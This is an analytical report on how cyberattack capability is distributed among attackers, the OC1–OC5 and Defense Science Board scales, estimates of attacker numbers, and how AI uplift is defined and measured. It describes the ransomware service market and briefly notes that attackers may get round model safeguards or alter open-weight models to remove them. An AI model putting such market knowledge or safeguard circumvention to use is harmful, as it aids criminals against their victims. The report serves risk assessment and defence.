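# How Offensive Cyber Capability Is Distributed Among Attackers and How Much Frontier AI Adds to It

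## What a cyberattack requires and who carries one out

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to get into, disrupt or steal from a computer system without its owner's permission. Attackers, whom official documents call "threat actors", differ enormously in what they can do. Some are individuals who run software they found online against whatever machine is exposed. At the other extreme, intelligence services employ permanent staff who may spend months preparing for a single target. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers have tried to estimate how skill is spread among attackers and how much the most capable AI models raise it.

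Both estimates are hard to interpret without some idea of the work an attack involves. An attack consists of several jobs, some of which require technical skill, while others require money, equipment or a group of people who can rely on one another.

### The stages of an intrusion

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, divides an attack into four stages. In the survey stage, the attacker gathers information about the target, such as what software it runs and who works there, much of it from public sources. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to exploit a weakness, for instance by emailing an employee a malicious attachment. In the breach stage, the attacker exploits the weakness to gain unauthorised access. The last stage, which the NCSC calls "affect", covers everything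 after the breach, from spreading to other machines and keeping access to achieving the attacker's final goal, such as copying documents, redirecting payments or shutting the system down. A persistent attacker may repeat these stages, and any of them can fail.

A popular and more detailed model, from the American defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. It includes separate stages for preparing malicious software (malware) before the breach, installing it afterwards, and maintaining a channel through which the attacker controls it.

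Most attacks depend on a vulnerability, a weakness in a system that an attacker can use. It may be a programming mistake, a legitimate feature open to misuse, or a default password that nobody changed. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. When a software maker learns of a flaw in its product, it can issue a patch, a correction that protects only the users who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet, usually because the maker does not know about it. Attackers can also use social engineering, which targets people instead of software, for example by tricking an employee into handing over a password.

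Two attackers who both "exploit a vulnerability" may therefore have done very different things. Finding a zero-day can take expert analysts months, according to the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). In 2016 the NCSC reported that such flaws were selling for hundreds of thousands of pounds. Using a flaw that already has a patch is far cheaper. According to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), by the NCSC and Britain's National Crime Agency, criminals study the patch to work out what it corrects, and in most cases an exploit is widely available on their forums in less than a week. An attacker then mainly needs to find a target that has not installed the patch.

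The NCSC similarly distinguishes "bespoke" capability, which someone develops for a specific purpose, from "commodity" tools, which anyone can get online and which are relatively simple to use. Once defenders discover a bespoke technique, it usually becomes a commodity, sometimes within a few days.

Rodriguez and colleagues assess each stage of an attack by the time, human effort and specialist knowledge it requires, and by how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They name vulnerability research, exploit development and sophisticated social engineering as the stages that have traditionally kept less skilled attackers out of advanced operations. That list seems to rest more on professional judgement than on measurement, and it has little bearing on simple attacks such as guessing a weak password, which takes almost no technical ability.

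### What an attacker can buy

Ransomware is the clearest example of how much of an attack depends on things other than skill. It is malware that locks a victim's files, usually by encrypting them, so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. Many groups also steal the data and threaten to publish it, and some now skip the encryption and rely on the threat alone.

One gang can do all of this itself, but the NCSC and the National Crime Agency describe a market in which a different criminal can supply each part of the work.

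| Part of the attack | Who supplies it | What it costs or demands |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | Criminal marketplaces | Typically under $100 for most services |
| Tested access to a company's network | Access brokers, who gather logins in bulk and pick out the valuable ones | Thousands of dollars, depending on the victim |
| The ransomware itself | Groups that sell the code or rent it out | As little as $2,000 for the code, or a share of the ransom |
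| Taking over the network | The "affiliate" who rents the ransomware | The larger part of the work, and more skill |
| Negotiating and publishing stolen data | Often the group that rents out the ransomware | Websites and a messaging system |
| Turning cryptocurrency into cash | Laundering services and complicit exchanges | Financial contacts |

The prices are from 2023 and will have changed, but they matter less than the division of labour. The two agencies say that writing ransomware is not technically challenging. The groups that rent it out keep the smaller part of the ransom, which was about 45 per cent until competition pushed it down. Most incidents result from unpatched devices, poor passwords or the lack of a second check at login, not from sophisticated techniques. Criminals mostly take whatever access they can get instead of picking a victim in advance, partly because few victims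 pay, so they need to attack many.

A cyberattack also needs management. The group behind the Conti ransomware paid most of its operators a salary plus commission. In early 2022 its leader apparently left with most of the money. A digital wallet linked to that leader held about $95 million. The group had to disband for a time because it could not pay wages, even though its operators presumably still knew as much about breaking into networks as before.

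This market makes it harder to count capable attackers. Someone who could never find a vulnerability can rent or buy the results of another person's skill, and investigators often cannot tell from the finished attack who did which part. According to the two agencies, it is often impossible to attribute a ransomware incident to a single party.

### The kinds of attacker

Official descriptions usually sort attackers by motive, which is only a rough guide to ability. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022), for example, has separate categories for states, criminals, hacktivists, terrorist groups, thrill-seekers and insiders.

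Novices, meaning people without training or experience in attacking computer systems, are not a separate category there. They are found among thrill-seekers, who attack for satisfaction, but also among criminals and hacktivists. Hacktivists, who act for a political or ideological cause, often rely on widely available tools that take little skill to use, as do thrill-seekers and terrorist groups. The Canadian Centre judges that hacktivist attacks often have no lasting effect beyond damage to the target's reputation, though some have caused physical and financial harm. An insider, such as a disgruntled employee, may need no technical skill because the employer has already given them access.

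Criminals, who mostly want money, vary more than any other kind of attacker. The largest groups run much like companies, with offices, holiday entitlement and sick pay. Smaller groups and individual traders work around them, selling one another the services described above. The main criminal threat to Britain comes from Russian-speaking groups. Some have known links to the Russian state, but the National Crime Agency thinks that in most cases the state only tolerates what they do.

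Hackers for hire break into systems for paying clients. They are part of a wider commercial trade that the NCSC assessed in 2023. The assessment also covered companies that sell clients the ability to spy on chosen targets ("hacking as a service") and the sale of components such as zero-day exploits (Digital Watch, *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services*). According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2023), some of these products were on a par with those of government hacking groups.

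The companies in this trade are numerous and hard to trace. Messieh (2024), in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, mapped 435 entities in 42 countries connected to the spyware market, the part of the trade that deals in covert surveillance of phones and computers. A later study in the same series, the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), identifies brokers and resellers as essential links between makers and buyers, and as a gap in current policy. Much of what these firms sell has lawful uses. *State Permissive Behaviours and Commercial Offensive-Cyber Proliferation*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, gives the examples of police work and penetration testing, in which a company authorises a simulated attack on its own systems. Governments have so far relied on voluntary restraint. Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through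 international Pall Mall Process* that in November 2026 the United States joined Britain and France in backing industry guidelines that human rights groups consider too weak.

States are often the most sophisticated attackers. They have dedicated staff, can plan over long periods and pursue aims such as espionage or gaining a foothold in another country's power grid before a conflict. Analysts call the top tier "advanced persistent threats". These are mostly state groups, with a few highly skilled criminal ones. Not every state has such a group, but according to the Canadian Centre, governments without a developed programme can buy commercial tools and hire from a growing international pool of talent. The NCSC reported in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought spyware. British intelligence now puts the number of states with commercial intrusion tools at roughly 100, according to SC Media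 UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and neither shows how well the buyers use these tools.

Counts of actual attacks have a similar limitation. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, attributed three quarters of the attacks on British infrastructure to states (Computer Weekly, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, 2026). That figure covers only attacks that somebody detected and traced, and it is a poor measure of skill because capable attackers do not always show what they can do. The NCSC's 2026 annual review notes that state-linked groups often get in through flaws for which a patch has long been available (reported in Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Ordinary tools are often good enough and make the culprit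 harder to identify, so a simple attack is weak evidence that the attacker lacks skill. Formal schemes for grading attackers try to address this problem by considering resources and organisation as well as technique.

### Frontier AI and how researchers test it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025) defines frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced systems", so the models that qualify change over time. A frontier model tested two years ago may be much less capable than those an ordinary subscriber can use now.

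On its own, a model takes in text or other data and produces an output. An agent is a model that its operator has set up to use tools and carry out many steps with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition of an agent the ability to make plans and to adapt when the outcome of a step is uncertain. Attacks are long sequences in which the result of one step determines the next, so an attacker using a model that only answers questions still needs a person who can act on each answer. An agent can carry out a step itself, read the error message if it fails and try again.

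Developers put safeguards on their models to stop them from helping with harmful requests or to limit who may use them. These safeguards work best while the developer runs the model on its own computers and can monitor its use. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. In 2025 the NCSC thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would concentrate on getting around the safeguards of available models and would sell the resulting tools as a service to novices, hackers for hire and hacktivists. If so, AI would reach the least skilled attackers through a market much like the one that already supplies them with ransomware.

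Researchers often test models with capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises first devised for people. The player must find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", in a deliberately weak system. Scoring is easy because the player either produces the text or does not. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 of these challenges, ranging from tasks that a practitioner with limited experience should manage to ones that can trouble an expert. Most such challenges test a single skill or a short series of steps.

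A cyber range, a simulated computer network on which someone can try an attack from start to finish, is closer to a real intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built two for *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. One imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 14 hours. The other imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps. Ranges test whether a model can combine separate skills, which isolated challenges do not test. They still leave out much of what the ransomware trade depends on, such as recruiting partners, paying wages and laundering ransoms.

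*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI to assist their operations. In its latest annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. That could mean that already capable attackers get more done. It could also mean that people who could never have mounted a serious attack now can, so defenders would face a larger number of capable opponents as well as busier ones. Distinguishing these effects requires knowing how many attackers can carry out each kind of attack and how far AI changes that.

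## How attackers are graded and how many there are at each level

Counting capable attackers requires first defining "capable". Governments and researchers have published several scales of attacker capability, and the same person can be near the bottom of one and in the middle of another.

### Three public scales

In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. The report sorts attackers into six tiers, mainly by what they can do with vulnerabilities. Attackers in tiers I and II exploit known vulnerabilities, and those in tier I do so with tools written by others. Attackers in tiers III and IV discover new vulnerabilities. Tiers V and VI include only states that can create vulnerabilities, for example by tampering with a product before it reaches the customer.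 Creating them may take years and cost billions of dollars. A tier VI state can also combine its cyber operations with the rest of its military and intelligence services.

RAND, an American research institute, grades operations on a different basis in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how AI companies can stop attackers from stealing their models. Its five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, describe the people, time, money and infrastructure available to an operation. The researchers drew on interviews with 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. The table below shortens the definitions set out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). An operation belongs to a level if it is roughly as capable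 as the operation described there, or somewhat less capable.

| Level | People | Time and budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | None, and no access to the target |
| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure already in place |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure already in place |
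| OC4 | 100 people with experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and similar fields | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

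Halstead and Righetti point out that the resources rise about tenfold from one level to the next, except from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, where they rise about a hundredfold.

RAND treats the levels as thresholds on a continuum. Each level includes everything below it, so a state that can run OC5 operations can also run OC2 ones. An operation's level therefore depends on how much effort the attackers put in as well as on who they are. When experienced hackers "spray and pray", attacking whatever they can reach, RAND counts the result as OC1, and it counts the lower-priority work of capable groups as OC2. RAND believes that even the most advanced states seldom mount OC5 operations.

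The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024) sorts attackers into only three groups to judge which gain most from AI. The top group is highly capable states, which have ample resources and strong skills in both AI and cyber operations. The second group is other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised criminals, all of which are skilled but have some limits on their resources. The third group is less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, who have novice skills and little money. The NCSC also rates intent as high in the top two groups and opportunistic in the third.

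The scales disagree most about organised crime. Halstead and Righetti give well-known criminal groups as examples of OC3, a level below North Korea and Iran. The NCSC puts organised criminals alongside capable states, and the Defense Science Board's tier IV could include both. The scales disagree largely because they measure different things. A criminal group might find vulnerabilities as well as a mid-sized state does, and a scale based on technique would put the two together. But the group cannot tap its own country's telephone network or shield its members from prosecution, and OC4 includes resources of that kind.

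Researchers who study AI and cyberattacks have mostly adopted the OC levels. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report on protecting the knowledge behind AI models, matches five levels of security to the same five levels of attacker.

### Grading attackers instead of operations

The OC levels apply to operations, so anyone counting attackers has to convert them into levels for attackers. Halstead and Righetti grade each attacker by the most demanding operation it can carry out, so a criminal group that can manage OC3 operations but nothing higher is an OC3 attacker. The research organisation SaferAI uses the same rule in a set of numerical risk models described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

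This conversion makes counting possible but loses much detail. Halstead and Righetti count each state as a single attacker, however many teams it employs. They also assume that all attackers at a level are equally capable, so North Korea is rated equal to Iran, and the United States equal to China. They make this assumption to simplify the analysis and do not argue that it is accurate.

RAND warns that the attackers within each level are diverse, especially at OC3. It asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible 38 ways of stealing a model would be at each level, against an average technology company with only standard protections. The scores describe the most capable attacker within each level, so they probably overstate what a typical one can do. By these scores, eight of the 38 methods are infeasible up to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5.

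The experts agreed much more closely about attackers at OC1 to OC3 than about those at OC4 and OC5. Among other things, they disagreed about whether an attacker could have a ready supply of zero-days rather than finding them one at a time. Few people know what the best-resourced states can do, and those who do can seldom talk about it, so published grades are probably least reliable at the highest levels.

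### Attackers who fit the scales badly

A novice who rents ransomware has little skill but uses a product that professionals built. Such a novice clearly fits the Defense Science Board's tier I, which consists of people who depend on others for their tools, but is harder to place on the OC scale. One person working for a few days looks like OC1, but even the cheapest ransomware code cost $2,000 in 2023, twice the OC1 budget. The services that come with some rentals are closer to the infrastructure of OC3.

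Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by grading the people who carry out the intrusion. They class ransomware affiliates who work alone or in pairs as OC2 and ten-person affiliate groups as OC3, even though both may rent the same software from the same supplier. This seems sensible because renting the software does not make a novice good at taking over a network.

A highly skilled individual with no organisation presents the reverse problem. Someone who can find and exploit a zero-day alone belongs in at least the Defense Science Board's tier III. On the OC scale, the same person reaches OC2 at most, because OC3 describes the work of ten professionals. Exceptional expertise appears only at OC5, which describes an operation with 1,000 people. The OC scale would therefore usually give an exceptional attacker working alone the same grade as a competent one.

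For the theft of a well-guarded AI model, this may be fair, since such a theft probably takes more than one exploit. It is less convincing for attacks that depend mainly on a single exploit. Halstead and Righetti study one such type, the worm, which is malware that spreads from machine to machine without further effort by the attacker. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states were behind the recent major cases. The harm that one person can do with a few weeks and $10,000 therefore depends heavily on how well other people defend their systems, so a grade does not correspond to a fixed amount of damage.

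Insiders fit awkwardly into these levels for a similar reason. RAND lists disgruntled employees at OC3, next to criminal syndicates and well-resourced terrorist organisations. An employee may have no budget, team or technical training, but already has the access that an outsider would need a team to obtain.

A state that buys its tools has money and legal cover but may have few skilled operators. It could be graded OC4 on its budget even though its staff would struggle to reach OC3. The tools are a poor guide to the state's level because their quality reflects the seller's skill.

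Leaked tools cause the same confusion. Two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, relied on exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploits in April, and the attacks followed in May and June. Halstead and Righetti attribute WannaCry to North Korea, an OC4 attacker that was in effect using an OC5 state's work. North Korea's own additions were less impressive. Because of errors in the code and the payment system, the worm's bitcoin addresses received only about $250,000.

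The OC levels describe operations in terms of human effort, but an operation only has to be comparable to the one described, and the wording doesn't require people to do the work. If an AI agent gave a novice the results that ten professionals could achieve in several months, the operation would arguably be OC3, except that the novice would still lack the infrastructure. On the Defense Science Board's scale, an agent that found new vulnerabilities could move its user from tier I to tier III.

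Murray and colleagues, and Halstead and Righetti, avoid this difficulty by fixing the attacker's grade first and then asking what attackers of that grade could do with AI. An OC1 attacker who uses an AI agent is more dangerous but is still graded OC1. This convention is better for measuring the effect of AI, because if attackers moved up a level whenever AI helped them, researchers would have no stable group to compare before and after. However, the number of OC1 attackers could then stay the same while the number of people able to mount a serious attack multiplied.

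### An estimate for every level

Halstead and Righetti give a rough number of attackers at each level.

| Level | Examples | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial espionage organisations | 100–1,000 |
| OC4 | Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
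| OC5 | The most capable states, such as the United States, China and Russia | About 5 |

These figures are informed guesses from a small survey of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each wave. In one wave, only four of the 17 respondents were cybersecurity experts. Halstead and Righetti describe the numbers as uncertain, and the ranges for OC2 and OC3 each span a factor of ten.

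The general shape of the distribution is more believable than any single figure. The numbers fall most steeply between OC2 and OC3, by roughly a factor of a hundred. That is also where the definitions change from one person with $10,000 to ten people with $1 million. If AI enabled one in a hundred OC2 attackers to work at OC3, the number of attackers with OC3 abilities would roughly double. If it enabled one in a hundred OC4 attackers to work at OC5, the change would hardly be noticeable. This comparison is loose, because an OC2 attacker is normally a person and an OC3 attacker is normally a group.

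The number of attackers also matters because few people who could cause widespread damage would choose to. With about a million OC1 attackers, Halstead and Righetti think it almost certain that at least one would release a destructive worm in a given year if able to. They consider the few attackers at the top less likely to do so, since a state risks retaliation, diplomatic consequences and damage to its own systems or those of its allies.

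The table would look very different if it counted people instead of attackers. RAND cites 2023 testimony in which the FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. That is more than the highest estimate of the number of OC2 attackers worldwide, yet China counts as one attacker at OC5. The number of attackers is more useful for questions about who might decide to attack, and the number of skilled people is more useful for questions about how much work attackers can do.

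### Counts of states

States are few enough to list, but deciding which of them have a capability worth counting is difficult. The estimates for OC4 and OC5 add up to between 15 and 55, while British intelligence says roughly 100 states have commercial intrusion tools. If both figures are right, at least 45 of the states with such tools fall short of OC4. These states may be able to break into a dissident's phone but not to sustain a long campaign against a well-defended network.

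Figures on money and activity give some idea of the differences among the states at the top, although they are patchy and old. RAND collected several of them:

- American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to the *Washington Post*.
- The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and a further $2.6 billion to training.
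- North Korea allegedly spends between 10 and 20 per cent of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. The source is a BBC report from 2015.

Taken at face value, North Korea's budget would pay for 40 to 80 operations a year at the OC4 ceiling of $10 million each. Counting North Korea as one attacker is reasonable when the question is which states could mount an OC4 operation, but it hides how many each state could run at once. The true number could be higher because, as RAND notes, states reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for, so each further operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer.

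### Counts of ransomware groups

Ransomware groups are more visible than most attackers because many publish the names of their victims. The security company Secureworks reported that the number of groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68 after police took down LockBit, then a leading ransomware operation. By another count, 68 groups were active in 2023 and 95 in 2024. The FBI's internet crime centre recorded 67 new ransomware variants in 2024. Murray and colleagues infer from these figures that roughly 80 operators rent out ransomware.

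The number of groups can rise even if the number of criminals does not, because when police break up a large operation, its affiliates may join several smaller ones or continue on their own. The number of software variants is an even weaker measure, since one group can produce several.

The number of affiliates is less certain. LockBit had about 190 before the takedown and more than 2,500 victims over four years, an average of roughly 13 victims per affiliate, or about three a year. Two affiliates who pleaded guilty in the United States had each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years. Affiliate counts thus include everyone with access to the software, some of whom may hardly use it.

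### The baseline in SaferAI's models

SaferAI's work is the most detailed public attempt to estimate the number of attackers from such material. It models nine types of attack: one at OC1, two at OC2, three at OC3, two at OC4 and one at OC5. Each model starts from a baseline, which includes the number of attackers who would carry out that type of attack with little or no help from AI. The data come from the security press, government agencies, police and security companies. A specialist reviewed each model.

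Murray and colleagues work through one baseline in full as an example, for OC3 groups of about ten people that attack medium-sized companies (75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in revenue). The groups get in through a vulnerability in internet-facing software, steal data and then encrypt it. Murray and colleagues narrow down the estimate in five steps.

| Step | Assumption | Number left |
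|---|---|---|
| All ransomware affiliates | 150 for each of the three largest operators and 50 for each of five others | 700 |
| Groups of about ten people | One third of affiliates, rounded down | 200 |
| Groups that attack companies of this size | 40 per cent | 80 |
| Groups that both steal and encrypt data | 40 per cent | 32 |
| Groups that get in through a software vulnerability | 29 per cent | About 10 |

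The most likely value is therefore ten groups. Murray and colleagues vary the assumptions to get a low estimate of one and a high estimate of 40, which they treat as the 5th and 95th percentiles. Ten is the baseline for one narrow type of attack, not an estimate of all ransomware groups or all OC3 attackers.

Some steps have much better support than others. Murray and colleagues extrapolate the affiliate numbers from LockBit at its peak to two other large operators, because the top three groups accounted for 53 per cent of attacks. The five smaller operators are an assumption, and so is the one-third share of ten-person groups, for which they cite no data. The total also leaves out most of the roughly 80 operators they identified a step earlier. Adding ten affiliates for each of the others would double the 700, unless the same people work for several operators.

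The share of groups that both steal and encrypt data is especially hard to estimate, and Murray and colleagues call the evidence "rather unclear". Their sources report data theft in 83 to 96 per cent of ransomware cases, but a case can involve theft without encryption. They settled on 40 per cent based on one website's statistics, which came closest to the definition they needed.

Several of these percentages describe incidents or victims, but the calculation applies them to groups. The 29 per cent, for example, comes from a survey by the security company Sophos and is the share of incidents that began with an exploited vulnerability. A group may use a vulnerability one week and a stolen password the next, so the result is more like ten groups' worth of activity than ten identifiable gangs. This matters little in a model that later multiplies the number of groups by the number of attacks,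 but it would be misleading in a count of actual groups.

Murray and colleagues also check whether their numbers imply a plausible income. The 700 affiliates would include about 3,000 people, with 200 groups of ten and 500 affiliates working alone or in pairs. If all of them earned what the model implies for the ten groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The similarity lends some support to the overall scale but does not confirm the number of attackers, because twice as many people earning half as much would fit equally well.

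The intermediate figure of 200 ten-person groups may be more informative than the final figure of ten. It falls within Halstead and Righetti's range of 100 to 1,000 for OC3, although they used a different method. Since OC3 also includes terrorist organisations, industrial spies and criminals who do not use ransomware, the total is presumably above 200 if SaferAI's assumptions are right. The 500 smaller affiliates would make up at most a twentieth of the estimated OC2 attackers, and ransomware data provide very little information about the rest.

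### Why the counts are partial

Every count depends on attacks that somebody noticed. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Groups at that level usually operate for years before anyone discovers them, so a count based on known attacks will miss more at the top of the scale than in the middle.

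Failed attacks are missing from the data too. Murray and colleagues explain that attackers mostly publicise their successes, and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Ransomware statistics therefore probably miss many novices who try and fail, who are the sort of attackers AI might help succeed.

Dividing the number of reported attacks by a plausible rate of attacks per person does not give a reliable estimate of the number of attackers, because sources define an attack so differently. One source that Murray and colleagues consulted reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That would be about 160,000 attempts per year for each of their estimated 3,000 affiliates, or roughly 500 a day, of which only a handful succeed. They suspect that such totals count every malicious email, or perhaps every automated scan, as a separate attack.

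Investigators may know about an attack without knowing who carried it out or how skilled they were. Halstead and Righetti reviewed the worst worm attacks from 1998 to 2023 and could not establish a motive for about 30 per cent of them. For many of the early worms, they cannot tell whether the author was an OC1 or an OC2 attacker. The trade in ready-made tools adds to the uncertainty.

The criminal market also changes faster than the data. The group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly just steals them. Under the definition in SaferAI's worked example, a group that makes this switch is no longer counted, even though it is no less active or capable.

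The table by Halstead and Righetti appears to be the closest thing to a public estimate of the full distribution, though it gives only orders of magnitude. Experts largely agree about what attackers at the lower levels can do, but nobody has counted them. Analysts could name most of the states at the top but disagree about their capabilities. The data is best for OC3, mainly because ransomware groups advertise, yet SaferAI's range for that level is still one to 40.

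This uncertainty matters when estimating how many more people could carry out a given attack with AI, because the estimate depends on a baseline count of attackers, and for novices that count could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Proportional estimates, such as a doubling of the success rate among attackers of a given grade, can be made without knowing how many there are.

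## What uplift means and how it is expressed

Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's results due to AI, compared with the same attacker's results without it. One way to express it is as a change in the success rate, such as a doubling. A novice who breaks into a test network with a model's help has not necessarily gained anything from the model, because the same novice might have got in using only a search engine. Nobody can observe the same attempt both with and without AI, so researchers have to estimate one side of the comparison, often from a similar group of people who work without AI.

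### Success rates, times and costs

Researchers can compare two success rates by subtracting or by dividing, and the choice can change who appears to gain more. The figures in this table are invented.

| Attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2% | 6% | 4 percentage points | 3 |
| Professionals | 60% | 75% | 15 percentage points | 1.25 |

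AI raises the novices' success rate by a larger ratio, but the professionals' by more percentage points. If each group made 1,000 attempts, AI would add 40 successes for the novices and 150 for the professionals. If the novices made 100,000 attempts instead, AI would add 4,000 successes for them. Neither the ratio nor the percentage-point gain is much of a guide to total harm without the number of attempts.

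Ratios are hard to interpret when the success rate without AI is high or low. Professionals who already succeed 60 per cent of the time cannot improve by more than a factor of 1.67, however good the model is. At the low end, suppose one novice in 50 succeeds without AI and three in 50 succeed with it, a difference of 4 percentage points and a ratio of 3. If that one novice had failed, the difference would have risen to 6 points, but the ratio would have been undefined because the baseline would have been zero.

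Small improvements also multiply when an attack has several steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker who reaches any step has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. The whole attack succeeds about 3.1 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If AI raises the chance at every step to 60 per cent, the attack succeeds about 7.8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵), so a ratio of 1.2 at each step becomes a ratio of about 2.5 overall. But if AI makes four steps certain and the attacker cannot do the fifth, every attack still fails. A test of one step can therefore badly understate or overstate how much AI helps with the whole attack.

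For attackers who would succeed even without AI, uplift can be expressed as a ratio of completion times. If a job takes ten hours without AI and four with it, the ratio is 2.5. This measure is unreliable when many people fail, because they have no completion time. Suppose two out of ten novices finish without AI, in five hours on average, and six out of ten finish with it, in eight hours on average. The average times make it look as if AI slowed the novices down, even though three times as many finished with it.

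Cost can combine labour, time and equipment in a single figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind use this measure. They look for bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10 per cent of an attack's total resources, and estimate how much AI reduces the cost of each. If a bottleneck accounts for $6,000 of a $10,000 attack and AI halves that cost, the total falls by 30 per cent, to $7,000. That saving would hardly matter to a state, but it could let someone with only $8,000 afford the attack.

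### More successes, more attacks or bigger victims

SaferAI's risk models separate three kinds of uplift. Murray and colleagues use "efficacy uplift" for an increase in the probability that an attack succeeds, and "volume uplift" for an increase in the number of attacks that attackers can launch. "Target uplift" is the ability to go after larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. Each kind affects a different part of the calculation behind their estimates:

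expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

If ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $10 million a year. Doubling the success rate, the number of attempts or the damage per success would raise it to $20 million, and doubling all three would raise it to $80 million.

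Target uplift can look like a decline to anyone who measures only success rates. If a group switched from attacking small companies to attacking large ones, its success rate might fall from 5 to 2 per cent while the damage per success rose from $1 million to $10 million. The expected harm per attempt would quadruple, from $50,000 to $200,000. Murray and colleagues try to capture this with two pairs of models that differ in victim size. One pair covers ransomware attacks on small and large companies, and the other covers sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

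There is no settled way to weigh a small uplift for many people against a large uplift for one attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists this as an open question. A model that helps each novice only slightly might still lead to more attacks than defenders can handle.

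### What a model can do and what attackers gain from it

A model's autonomous capability is what it achieves without a person's help, and it can differ greatly from the uplift the model gives. A model that solves 60 per cent of a set of challenges alone could take a novice from 2 per cent to roughly 60, provided the novice can set it up and leave it running. The same model might add little for an expert who already solves 90 per cent. A model that cannot finish any of the challenges may still help a person past an error that would have stopped them. Tests of models alone are therefore evidence about uplift, but estimating uplift from their scores requires assumptions about the user.

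Potential uplift is what attackers would gain if they used an AI model well, and realised uplift is what they gain in practice. Suppose a model could raise the success rate of 100 criminal groups from 10 to 20 per cent, but only 30 use it. The average rises to 13 per cent, so the realised uplift is 3 percentage points out of a potential 10. SaferAI's risk models estimate potential uplift, since they assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI.

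Safeguards create a similar gap. In another invented example, an attacker might succeed 10 per cent of the time without AI, 30 per cent with an unrestricted model and 14 per cent with the safeguarded version sold to the public. The uplift is 20 percentage points without safeguards and 4 with them. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to a model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by altering an open-weight model. That assumption is reasonable for open-weight models. For a closed model, it gives the upper end of the range, and the real uplift falls further below that the better the safeguards hold.

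### The choice of baseline

"Without AI" is ambiguous because attackers already have AI. Suppose an attacker succeeds 10 per cent of the time with no AI, 20 per cent with a model that anyone can download, and 24 per cent with a new model. The new model's uplift is 14 percentage points over no AI, which measures how much AI has changed the threat, and 4 points over the downloadable model, which measures what the new release adds.

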